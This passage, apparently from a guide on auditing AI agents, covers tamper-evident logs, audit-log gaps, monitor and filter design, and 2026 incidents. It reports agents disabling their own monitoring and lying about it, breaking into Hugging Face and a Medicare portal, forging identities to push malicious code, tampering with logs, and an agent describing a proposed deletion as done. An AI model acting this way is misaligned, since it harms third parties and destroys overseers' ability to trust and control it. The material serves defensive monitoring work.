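*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a prototype that combines most of these protections, along with measurements of the overhead each one adds. The prototype intercepts every tool call and writes an event with eight fields, which mostly hold the details listed under "Events worth recording". It stores the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, so that an investigator can notice when the two differ, and it has another field for the command's effects. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some suppliers may forbid customers to log it.

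Before hashing an event, the recorder converts it to a standard sequence of bytes. Without this step, two programs could write the same event's fields in different orders and get different hashes, which would look like tampering. The recorder then adds the event to a hash chain. It puts the full content in a separate store, which can be encrypted (see "Protecting privacy in the records").

After every 100 events, the recorder closes a batch and builds a Merkle tree. It hashes the events' codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one code, the root, remains. The company can then prove that an event belongs to the batch by sharing only seven other codes, without sharing the other 99 events. The recorder hashes each root together with the previous batch's result, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. In a final step called anchoring, it can publish the combined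 code on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite.

Bindschaedler and colleagues added these layers one at a time and ran each version on 10,000 simulated events. They also tampered with the log at ten positions, including the last two entries.

| Version | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forked histories detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
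| Plain log | 20 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields | 6 µs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| With batches | 49 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 48 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second. For the company in the earlier estimate, with 400,000 events a day, the full version would add about 19 seconds of computing and 100 MB of storage a day. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder was preparing a blockchain transaction, which a finished product could do in the background.

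The figure is 90% because one of the ten test positions was the last entry. In this design each entry stores the code of the one before it, so nothing checks the last one. In a real log only one entry among thousands is exposed in this way, but it records the most recent action, which an intruder may care about most. Closing a batch fixes this, but the newest entry presumably remains exposed until then.

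A forked history is a pair of logs that agree up to some point and then diverge. The company can show one to its auditor and the other to a customer. Each log is internally consistent, so checking either one alone doesn't reveal the fork. Anchoring exposes it because only one of the two logs matches the published code.

Structured fields also made the log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the policy check behind a simulated attack, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search by field returned only the correct match. The researchers chose the questions themselves, so real investigators may benefit less.

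These results come mostly from simulated workloads. To check them on real data, Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 38 events from five coding tasks, and the extra time was again tiny. They did not compare their system with signed logs or timestamping services that don't use a blockchain. The missing comparison hardly matters for chaining and batching, which add little overhead, but it leaves open whether anchoring on a blockchain is better value than the alternatives.

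### What a blockchain adds

An anchored code proves that a record existed in a particular form by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since. Brömme notes that it does not show whether the record is true, who wrote it, or whether the recorder captured the real event. An intruder who controls the recorder can suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute. In the customer-email case, an invented approval would look as sound on the blockchain as a real one.

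Anchors may also appear on the blockchain in a different order from the events. When several agents submit codes at about the same time, fees and network delays can affect which code the blockchain lists first, so the recorder has to number the events itself.

The blockchain also holds only a 32-byte code and a link to the previous one, not the log itself. If the company loses its records, the anchor proves only that a log existed. Events since the last anchor are unprotected too. At one event a second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of activity that an intruder on the machine could still rewrite, and a batch of 1,000 leaves about 17 minutes. An operator who wants more time to rewrite records can anchor late, so somebody has to check that the anchors arrive on schedule.

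Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work of 100 anchors on a test network and used it to project the cost. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At 400,000 events a day, the daily cost would be about $27,500 on the main blockchain or $9 on the cheaper network. Fees change a lot, so only the size of the gap between the two is reliable.

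Most organisations don't need a blockchain, even at $9 a day. Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that two companies with an agreed auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a shared public log. A blockchain is useful when organisations that never agreed on a neutral party end up in a dispute, for example when one company's agent gave a task to another's and each company blames the other for the result.

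### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was testing a product that relied on Microsoft's audit log when he noticed a gap in the log. It normally records each file that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can find and summarise a company's files, opens for a user. But Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without a record of the access. Korman explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that this could happen by accident or a user could cause it deliberately.

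Korman reported the problem to Microsoft the same day. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August, and on 14 August it said it had no plans to inform customers. He published his account instead. According to *AI assistant*, an article on the German technology news site heise, Michael Bargury, a founder of an AI start-up, had already described the gap at a security conference in August 2024.

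Microsoft gave Korman two reasons for not issuing a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It would install the fix automatically, so customers had nothing to do, and it had rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical". The first reason did not match the policy Microsoft published in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), which was to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers need not act. Korman concedes that the second reason was consistent with that policy.

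Korman objects to the policy itself, and he has the better argument. The catalogue's rules, which Microsoft quotes in the same announcement, also call for an entry when a flaw requires "risk assessment by parties other than" the supplier. An automatic update ends the danger from most flaws, but it does not restore log entries that were never written. A hospital that had used the log to establish who opened a patient's file in June would have needed to reconsider its conclusion, which it could not do without knowing about the gap. The missing entries would have hidden a theft, though Pistachio does not describe one.

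A similar gap appeared within weeks in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test by Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a company that sells monitoring products. The team created an agent, changed it in several ways and waited 24 hours. Four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged had left no entry, including changes to who could use the agent without signing in and to whether it logged its conversations. Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. In November Datadog found that two of them were again missing from the log some or all of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

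### Why a perfect chain can miss an event

A hash chain over either of these logs would have passed every test, because it links only the entries that arrive, and the missing events never did. Sequence numbers don't help if the recorder assigns them, because it numbers only the events it receives, so a missing event leaves no gap.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their system. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to an outsider which software it is running, so that nobody could switch off the recording without being noticed. They have not built this. It would make the recorder harder to bypass, but it would not have helped with Copilot, where the supplier's own software failed to produce the entries.

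Brömme notes that checking for completeness requires an independent source that defines which events to expect. The best source is usually the system the agent acted on.

### Comparing the agent's log with another log

The company can compare one day of the customer-email agent's log with the mail server's log, matching entries by message number.

| | Messages |
|---|---|
| In both logs | 209 |
| Only in the agent's log | 3 |
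| Only in the mail server's log | 6 |

Logs need to be matched entry by entry, because comparing only the totals can hide discrepancies. The agent's log has 212 messages and the server's has 215. The totals differ by three, but there are nine messages to explain, because three appear only in the agent's log and six only in the server's. If each log had the same number of unmatched messages, the totals would have agreed and comparing them would have shown no problem.

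The server may have rejected the three messages that appear only in the agent's log, or accepted them just after midnight and counted them on the next day. The agent may also have reported sending them without doing so. Suppose four of the six messages that appear only in the server's log are automatic receipts that the mail system sent from the agent's account. The other two are real emails missing from the agent's log, and somebody needs to read them that day. The agent's log therefore contains 209 of 211 real emails, or about 99%. A sudden fall in that figure probably means that an update has broken the recording, so it is worth tracking.

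The comparison works only if the two logs can fail separately. Copilot's customers had little to compare because, when Copilot opened a file, Microsoft's log showed a Copilot event instead of the usual entry for a person opening the file. If the Copilot event was missing, there might be no record that the file had been opened. Two logs that copy their entries from the same gateway have the same weakness.

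Where no independent log exists, a company can create known events, as Datadog did. For example, a test account could ask the agent to open five marked files every night, and a program could check for five entries in the morning. If the log randomly missed one access in ten, this test would have a 41% chance of revealing the gap on the first night and a 97% chance within a week. The requests need to vary, because a test that always uses the same words may never reveal a gap that occurs only with certain kinds of request.

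### Why an agent's own account is not evidence

Asking the agent what it did is not a reliable substitute for the comparison, because the answer comes from the same model that took the actions and can be wrong for the same reasons. An agent that misread an error message as a success will report a success. An agent that followed a hidden instruction may also follow an instruction to leave it out of the summary. An agent can also deny something it did. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring during routine tasks and that one of them had falsely denied it.

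Logging an agent's account of its actions does not make the account more reliable. The line "mail server accepted message M-55812" is evidence of what the server did if it comes from the server's reply, but only a claim if the agent wrote it. A signature would prove only that the agent made the claim. Agent Flight Recorder therefore records the outside system's response in its effects field and leaves out the agent's interpretation. The agent's account still has some use, because investigators can compare it with the server's log and look into any differences.

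### What can be recovered when logs are missing

When the agent's log is gone, investigators start with records from related systems. Datadog suggests that companies affected by the Copilot Studio gap search their sign-in records for people who used the tool during that period. Those records show who could have changed an agent, but not what any of them changed. In the customer-email case, the mail server and the recipient would still have the message, but neither copy would show who approved it.

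Sometimes the final text is the only remaining record of what agents did. If three agents worked on a report and someone pasted it into an email, nothing in the email shows which agent wrote a harmful paragraph. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, called implicit execution tracing, for identifying which agent wrote each part. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities. The method uses a secret key for each agent to shift these probabilities slightly, which leaves a faint statistical pattern in the agent's text. An auditor who has all the keys scores each stretch of the text against every key and marks where the best match changes from one agent to another.

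In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It did not measurably reduce the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

Identifying which agent wrote a passage is easier than identifying which agent caused a failure. Nian and colleagues tested the harder task on transcripts of failed runs, using three procedures in which a language model looks for the agent at fault. With complete transcripts from agents that carried the pattern, the procedures identified the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases. When the researchers removed the agents' names, accuracy fell to 21% to 24% with the pattern and 0% to 4% without it. With the names removed, the procedures found the exact step that went wrong in only 4% to 15% of cases.

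The method recovers some information, but an investigator who relied on it would blame the wrong agent, or none, more than three times in four. Every agent must also have its key before the incident, and the company must control how the model chooses tokens, which a customer who rents a model from a supplier usually can't do. Heavy rewriting erodes the pattern, and Nian and colleagues did not test the method against people who deliberately remove or forge it. Even a perfect result would identify only which agent wrote the text. It could show that the drafting agent wrote the paragraph containing forty customers' details, but not which database query produced them or whether anyone approved the email.

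## Detecting misuse and unauthorised actions

An organisation with a record it can trust still has to find the few harmful runs among thousands of harmless ones. An employee may use an agent to get data they are not allowed to see, an outsider may steer the agent through prompt injection, or the agent may go beyond its task unasked. The final action can be identical in all three cases. If a salesperson's agent fetches a list of unpaid invoices that only the finance department may read, an investigator has to trace where the request came from to find out which case it is.

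### The confused deputy

An office agent can easily become a confused deputy because it often needs broader access than the people who use it.

For example, employee 2093 in sales asks agent A-117 which customers are behind on their payments. The agent's account is allowed to read the invoice table because the agent also sends payment reminders, so the database returns 60 rows and the agent passes them on. The trace contains a clear request, a permitted query and a truthful answer. To spot the problem, a reviewer has to check what employee 2093 is allowed to read, which is recorded in the company's staff directory and not in the trace.

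A check can run before each query and allow it only if both the agent and the employee may read the table. This prevents most cases of employees using an agent to get data they can't open themselves, but it would also block agents that are meant to answer questions from such data. An agent that schedules holidays, for example, may have to read the whole team's calendar to tell one person which week is free. For such an agent, the company has to define what it may pass on as well as what it may read. If the agent works under a shared account and the log doesn't identify the employee, nobody can compare the agent's permissions with the employee's.

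A single request of this kind is weak evidence of bad intent, since the employee may not know the data is restricted. A warning like the one the hospital emailed to its staff is a sensible first response. Repeated requests after a warning are much stronger evidence, but detecting them requires monitoring employees (see "Protecting privacy in the records").

### Hidden instructions

A successful prompt injection usually leaves three log entries in this order: the employee's request, material from outside, and an action that fits the outside material better than the request. In the earlier example of the rival's contact details, a reviewer with all three entries can quickly match the agent's query to the customer's message, but one who has only the tool calls may wrongly suspect the employee.

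One agent can also receive the hidden instruction while another takes the harmful action. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) simulates a security team of four agents that receives a phishing email with instructions presented as coming from a trusted mail relay. The attacker wants the first agent, which sorts alerts, to get the others to approve the sender. The clearest sign of harm appears later, when an agent that researches threats edits the list of approved senders. Without monitoring, the agents release the attacker's mail from quarantine and report the case as resolved. When a second model monitors them, it traces the edit back to the email and blocks the edit. The research agent's entries alone would not have shown what caused the edit.

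### An agent that goes beyond its task

Sometimes an agent takes a harmful step that appears in neither the request nor the material it is working with. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found examples in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents attempted a simulated hacking challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and, without being instructed to deceive anyone, invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it.

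When an agent takes unauthorised actions, the trace often contains an obstacle shortly before the agent leaves its task. Some of AISI's prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. OpenAI found a similar pattern when it investigated how its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

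A long run in which the agent keeps trying new routes after refusals therefore deserves attention, even if every attempt fails.

These were tests with safeguards removed, so they don't show how often an office agent would behave this way. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that attempts to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of their previous rate when it used the instructions and software from its commercial coding product.

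The three sources can also overlap. In both incidents, agents left messages that other agents found and used. Such a message affects the second agent much like a prompt injection, except that it comes from one of the company's own agents. An investigator who examines only the second agent's run would wrongly blame an outsider.

### Rules on single events and on sequences

The simplest detection method tests each tool call by itself. A company might hold any email with more than 20 customer records attached if it is going to an outside address. A program can apply this rule almost instantly, and the company can tell the employee exactly why it held the email.

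Such rules catch only what the people who wrote them foresaw. When Zhang and colleagues examined harmful runs that their rules had missed, they found an upgrade of a software component and a call to a programming interface that wasn't on the keyword list. In two more runs, the missed step was a click on a web page. The log recorded the clicked item's number but not its text, so no rule could distinguish a "delete" button from a "cancel" button. To catch such clicks, the company would need to add the button's label to the log.

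A sequence rule tests a tool call together with earlier entries from the same run, since each step may be acceptable alone. Zhang and colleagues give two examples: the agent sends something out after sensitive data enters its context, or it takes a destructive action after a colleague makes a request.

The first rule fits the customer email, where a database query at step 3 led to an outside message at step 9, but it would also fire on nearly every other run, because agent A-117 reads customer data and writes to customers all day. It becomes useful with another condition, such as a query that returned records of more than one customer. Sequence rules also miss a sequence that is split between runs, unless the log links those runs. For example, the agent might save the customer list in a shared folder today, and another agent might email the file tomorrow. "Preventing leaks of sensitive data"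 covers ways of following the data itself.

### Departures from normal behaviour

Another method compares a run with the agent's own history. If A-117 normally reads one to three customer records per run, a run that reads 41 stands out even if nobody has written a rule about customer lists. The comparison can also cover the hours an agent works, the tools it uses, the addresses it contacts and how many of its calls fail.

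The method works better for an agent with one narrow job than for a general assistant, whose normal behaviour includes almost anything. A new agent has no history to compare with. Month-end reports and model updates can make many harmless runs look strange at once. Misuse that was already happening when the company collected the history is treated as normal. Small harms are also hard to detect. An injected request for one rival's phone number adds one record to the run, which stays well within A-117's usual range.

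### A language model that reads the trace

A language model can read the request, the material and the actions together and judge whether the actions follow from the other two, so it can flag a harmful action that no rule describes, including one in unusual wording. It is the only one of the four methods that comes close to what a careful human reviewer would do.

The auditor is also the slowest and most expensive check, and its verdicts are less predictable than a rule's. It reads the same hidden instructions that may have misled the agent, and it may follow them too. It can also judge only what it receives. In the design that Zhang and colleagues tested, the auditor gets the task, the agent's most recent entries and the full text of whatever the agent wrote, but the system shortens web pages and other ordinary tool output to save space. If the part it removes contains the hidden instruction,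 the auditor will see a strange action but not what caused it.

### Putting a filter before the auditor

Zhang and colleagues tried to get most of the benefit of a model auditor at much lower cost. Their system first uses rules for single events and sequences of events to select the tool calls that look risky. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then audits only those calls, before they take effect, and labels each one benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious label or three suspicious ones, the system flags the run, blocks the call, stops the agent and saves the evidence as an incident report.

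Nobody wrote the final rules by hand. A second copy of the model began with a rule that selected every action capable of changing something or sending information out, plus a general instruction for the auditor. It then received examples of missed harmful runs and false alarms, and proposed changes to both. The system accepted a change only if it raised this score:

J = D − F − 0.1 × C/C₀

D is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, C is the number of tokens the auditor uses per run, and C₀ is the number it used with the starting rules. The starting rules scored 0.475 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.325 on the 80 runs used for tuning. After five rounds, D had doubled to 0.95, F had risen to 0.075 and token use had fallen by 54%, which raised the score to 0.829.

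For the final test, Zhang and colleagues used 149 runs, 81 harmful and 68 harmless, from workplace tasks that were not part of the tuning. The tasks came from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark in which agents use files, a browser and a chat tool, and some simulated coworkers press them to do something unsafe.

| Method | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
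|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 66 (81.5%) | 8 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Starting filter, then audit | 30 (37.0%) | 9 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned filter, then audit | 59 (72.8%) | 4 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned filter missed a net seven more harmful runs, but halved the false alarms and used less than a third of the tokens. The starting filter did badly even though it sent most actions to the auditor, so the improved instructions for the auditor probably mattered at least as much as the choice of which actions to send.

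The model caught ten harmful runs only when it audited everything. In five, the filter had skipped the action that would have triggered an alert. In the other five, the model examined the relevant actions but underrated their severity. Adding more filter rules would therefore have fixed only half of these misses.

One of the skipped actions was the agent's final report. An alarm at that point may come after the damage is done, so the 81.5% isn't necessarily the share of harm that auditing every action would have prevented.

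### How far to trust these figures

Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 rested only on refusals by the supplier's safety filter rather than on the auditor's judgement. The filter sometimes refused to process a trace, mostly when the trace contained harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm. In one case the refusal depended on the word "silently" in a request for screenshots. Without those 14 detections, the detection rate would be at least 55.6%. It could be higher, because the audit stopped at the refusal and the auditor might have flagged the run later.

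Treating a model's refusal as an alarm is reasonable when deciding whether to block a call, but a refusal doesn't help an investigator who needs an explanation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that in July, commercial models refused to analyse the attack log because the suppliers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

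The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The test included only 68 harmless runs, so its four false alarms are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 14%. On a separate validation set of 74 runs, the tuned system flagged 24.2% of the harmless ones, twice as many as with the starting rules. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to harmless runs that the system repeatedly judged suspicious. The rule that raises an alarm after three suspicious verdicts added eight detections and one false alarm in the final test, but two detections and five false alarms in the validation set. A company should expect to adjust that rule for its own traffic.

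The runs were recorded from older models, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, which had no information about this monitor and could not adapt to it. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs where two separate labels agreed that the result was clearly safe or clearly unsafe. A company can't leave out its ambiguous cases, which are probably the hardest to judge.

Two further tests used simulated teams of agents. In the first, an outsider tried to extract a secret key, and in the second, a compromised agent tried to destroy a data store. In each test, the system caught all ten attacks and raised no false alarms on ten harmless runs. It used 82% fewer tokens than auditing every action in the first test and 86% fewer in the second. These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy because the harmless runs did not include legitimate work with sensitive data, which is likely to cause most false alarms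 in offices.

### What the rates mean for a working day

More than half of the test runs were harmful. In an ordinary company the share will be tiny, and this changes what an alarm means. The company in the earlier storage estimate has 500 agents that each carry out 20 runs a day, or 10,000 runs in total. Suppose that 10 of them are harmful. With the rates for the tuned filter:

- Real alarms: 10 × 72.8% ≈ 7
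- False alarms: 9,990 × 5.9% ≈ 589
- Share of alarms that are real: 7.28 ÷ (7.28 + 589) ≈ 1.2%

About 98.8% of alarms would therefore be false. The system also stops each agent it flags, so it would needlessly interrupt the work of about 589 employees a day ("Keeping monitored agents usable" covers the staff time lost). For half the alarms to be real at this detection rate, the system could flag only about one harmless run in 1,400, roughly one-eightieth of the rate in the test.

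The score used for tuning does not reflect this, because it gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of detection. At this company, one more point of detection catches one extra harmful run every ten days, while one more point of false alarms interrupts about 100 harmless runs a day. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on the harm. A bank might accept it for large payments, but hardly anyone would for calendar entries. A company that tunes such a filter should set the weights from its own numbers.

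| Method | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 8.2 | 1,179 | 0.7% |
| Tuned filter, then audit | 7.3 | 589 | 1.2% |
| Tuned filter, with the validation rates | 7.8 | 2,418 | 0.3% |
| Tuned filter, then a second check | 6.6 | 59 | 10% |

The last row assumes a second check that confirms 90% of the real alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones. This check wrongly dismisses less than one harmful run a day and cuts the number of alarms from almost 600 to about 65. But this works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If the same model rereads the same trace, it may reach the same verdict. If the second check dismissed only half of the false alarms, about 2% of the remaining alarms would be real.

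Asking the employee is a good second check for some harms. A question such as "Did you ask for this rival's contact details?" takes a few seconds to answer and should expose most injected instructions and many cases of an agent exceeding its task. It doesn't work against a confused deputy, where the agent uses its own access to do something the employee requested but isn't permitted to do, because the employee will confirm the request. In that case, the second check should be whether the employee has the necessary permissions.

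Ranking alarms can put the real ones first, though it doesn't reduce their number. The auditor's verdicts are a poor basis for ranking. If the company ignored alarms that came only from accumulated suspicions, about 6 real alarms and 440 false ones would remain, raising the real share to only 1.4%. Ranking by possible damage may work better. Suppose actions that are hard to undo, such as outside payments and bulk emails, account for 5 of the 7 real alarms but only 5% of the false ones. Reviewers who start with those would find 5 harmful runs among about 34 alarms. They would reach the other two later, which is tolerable if the check has already blocked the action.

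OpenAI adopted a form of ranking after its July incident. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of any worrying activity, but only the most severe alerts page someone day and night. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company in the example would come to a halt if it applied that rule to all 596 alarms.

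### Monitoring in live systems

Evidence from live systems comes mostly from incident reports, which give dates and causes but seldom detection rates. OpenAI reports that the monitor it now uses to read models' reasoning and actions would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, it also found that the automatic reviewer in its commercial coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Both results are plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it obtained them, and it did not publish false-alarm rates with them. At the rates in the table above, the number of false alarms would determine whether staff still took the alerts seriously.

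Three incidents from 2026 are a better guide to what happens in practice because their dates show how long each step took. In all three, an agent went beyond its task during testing or research.

| | AISI test | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful activity | 25 to 28 July | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| Detection | 28 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face, 19 July at OpenAI | By 12 August, at OpenAI |
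| Containment | Within about an hour of the alert | 13 July at Hugging Face, from 19 July at OpenAI | Repairs under way on 14 September |
| Notice to those affected | Before AISI's public report | 20 July | 10 September |

### The AISI test

AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm, not anyone reading the agents' traces. On the morning of 28 July, it flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity and found the malicious code proposal. The team stopped all related tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

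The response was quick, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI acknowledges that monitoring the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now adding such monitoring. During those three days, the main protection was a human maintainer who refused the code. The traces became useful after the alarm, when AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading to check all 122 runs. This check identified the other unsanctioned actions, whereas the network alert alone would have led AISI to only one run.

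### The Hugging Face break-in

Two companies could have detected this incident, and Hugging Face, the one under attack, detected it first. It uses a language model to sort security signals from its systems, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account by the IT company noze, dates the attacker's last action to 13 July, after the security team had cut network access.

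The accounts differ on how well this worked. According to noze, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or combined them at the time. Hugging Face says that combining the signals revealed the attack. Both accounts could be true if the signals were combined late. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

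OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the unauthorised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the test that would later produce the attack, and they identified the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that its incident-response leaders had not grasped the significance of the agents' communication at that point.

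There were ample records of the agents' activity. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board. Agents also tried to alter records of their own actions, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its monitors read. The failure was in judging the early alerts and acting on them, which a more detailed log would not have corrected.

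OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, for unusual use of accounts on an internal service. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They still did not know that these agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had published its disclosure three days before. They realised this on 20 July, when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. In its public notice the next day, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two security teams began working together. If Hugging Face had relied on OpenAI for a warning, it would have waited until a week after the attack ended.

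### The Medicare portal

In the slowest case, nobody received a live alarm. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister dated this to 18 June, which was early on 19 June in Canberra.

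OpenAI had a record of the run, but its security team discovered the break-in up to eight weeks later, after a review of billions of past runs. The team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

The review revealed something that live monitoring had missed, and it let OpenAI describe what the agent had read. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. But a late discovery is harmful when the agent has found a weakness in somebody else's system. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, so other attackers could probably have used it throughout the summer, and the agency had no reason to look for them.

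The notice also went unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI emailed it at 2:42 am on 10 September to an address where members of the public report security problems, and Services Australia's staff found it during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of the incident only nine days after the email. The public learned of it in late September, when SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported the prime minister's announcement.

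## Stopping errors early and undoing them

An error is harder to spot in a log than misuse because the actions behind it look normal. The employee is entitled to give the instruction, the agent uses its usual tools, and nobody tries to hide anything. Usually the only sign of trouble is a wrong result, such as a customer receiving too much money. Ordinary software often stops with an error message when something fails, but an agent can carry on without one, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). The effects of a bad early decision may not show until many steps later.

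*TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' faults to their source, includes a test case in which an error looks like normal work. An agent that pays suppliers has outdated instructions to send invoices under $50,000 down the ordinary payment route, when the correct limit is $25,000. When an invoice for $45,000 arrives, the agent sends it to accounts payable instead of the procurement department. The agent has permission for every step and follows its instructions, so a monitor looking for misuse would find nothing. The evidence is in the invoice's record, where one field shows that it needs procurement review and another shows that approval is still pending.

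In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) read 170 failed runs step by step and identified the decisive mistake in each. In about 30% of the runs, the agent had misread what a tool returned. Only one run failed because of a malformed tool call, which a simple validity check catches. To catch the other mistakes, a person or program has to compare what the agent is doing with what should happen.

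### Previews

A preview shows the effect of a change before the change happens. The agent's plan alone is not enough, because a plan like "Pay this invoice by the ordinary route" can sound fine even when it is wrong. A preview that showed the amount, the limit and the pending approval side by side would have exposed the mistake. For a bulk change, the preview should include the number of records affected and a few examples of old and new values.

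*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for running agents on company servers in which every tool that can act has a "propose" version. The agent drafts a change, and separate software applies the change later and keeps a history so that it can be reversed.

Railway, which hosts software and databases, has a similar feature. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, Abdelwahab explains that its dashboard lists changes and applies none of them until the user deploys them. In May 2026 this seems to have saved a customer's data. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, on Railway's forum, danniel-porto wrote that Railway's agent had reported erasing a storage volume and creating an empty one. Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", so neither had taken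 effect. The list of changes showed that the agent had described a proposed deletion as a finished one.

People who have to approve too many previews soon stop reading them (see "Keeping monitored agents usable"). A company should therefore reserve previews for changes that are large or hard to reverse.

### Checks before irreversible steps

A company can decide which steps need a check by sorting its tools according to what they change. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends including this information in each tool's definition, along with limits on use, checks to run beforehand and the expected result. An agent can then read a calendar freely but wait for a person's approval before deleting a database.

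The Aegis results indicate that a program can run the check fast enough to cover every call. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set before they took effect. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%) and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Users would not notice this delay because a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

The test is weak evidence about everyday errors. It used 48 selected attacks, including prompt injection, unauthorised tool use and data theft, and Aegis works partly by looking for signs of such risks in a call's text. A call that refunds £70 instead of £30 contains no such sign. The harmless calls were database queries, file reads, requests to other services and text processing, so the false-alarm rate for payments or deletions could be quite different. If each of the example company's 10,000 daily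 runs made ten tool calls, the measured rate would produce about 1,200 false alarms a day.

*Parallax* (2026) tested a similar check at two levels of strictness. The default settings blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of the 50 legitimate actions. The strictest settings blocked every attack, but also 36% of the legitimate actions. The three attacks that the default settings missed looked like routine work: deleting a temporary file, sending data to a plausible address, and running a command that seemed only to read information. Most errors look like routine work too, so a check that blocks only suspicious-looking actions will probably miss them.

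A better check for errors compares the values in an agent's tool call with an independent record. Before a refund goes out, a program can look up what the customer paid and what they returned. This check doesn't require judging intent, and it would also catch a fraudulent refund. But if the agent supplies the comparison figure, the check will repeat the agent's mistake.

### Limits on speed and value

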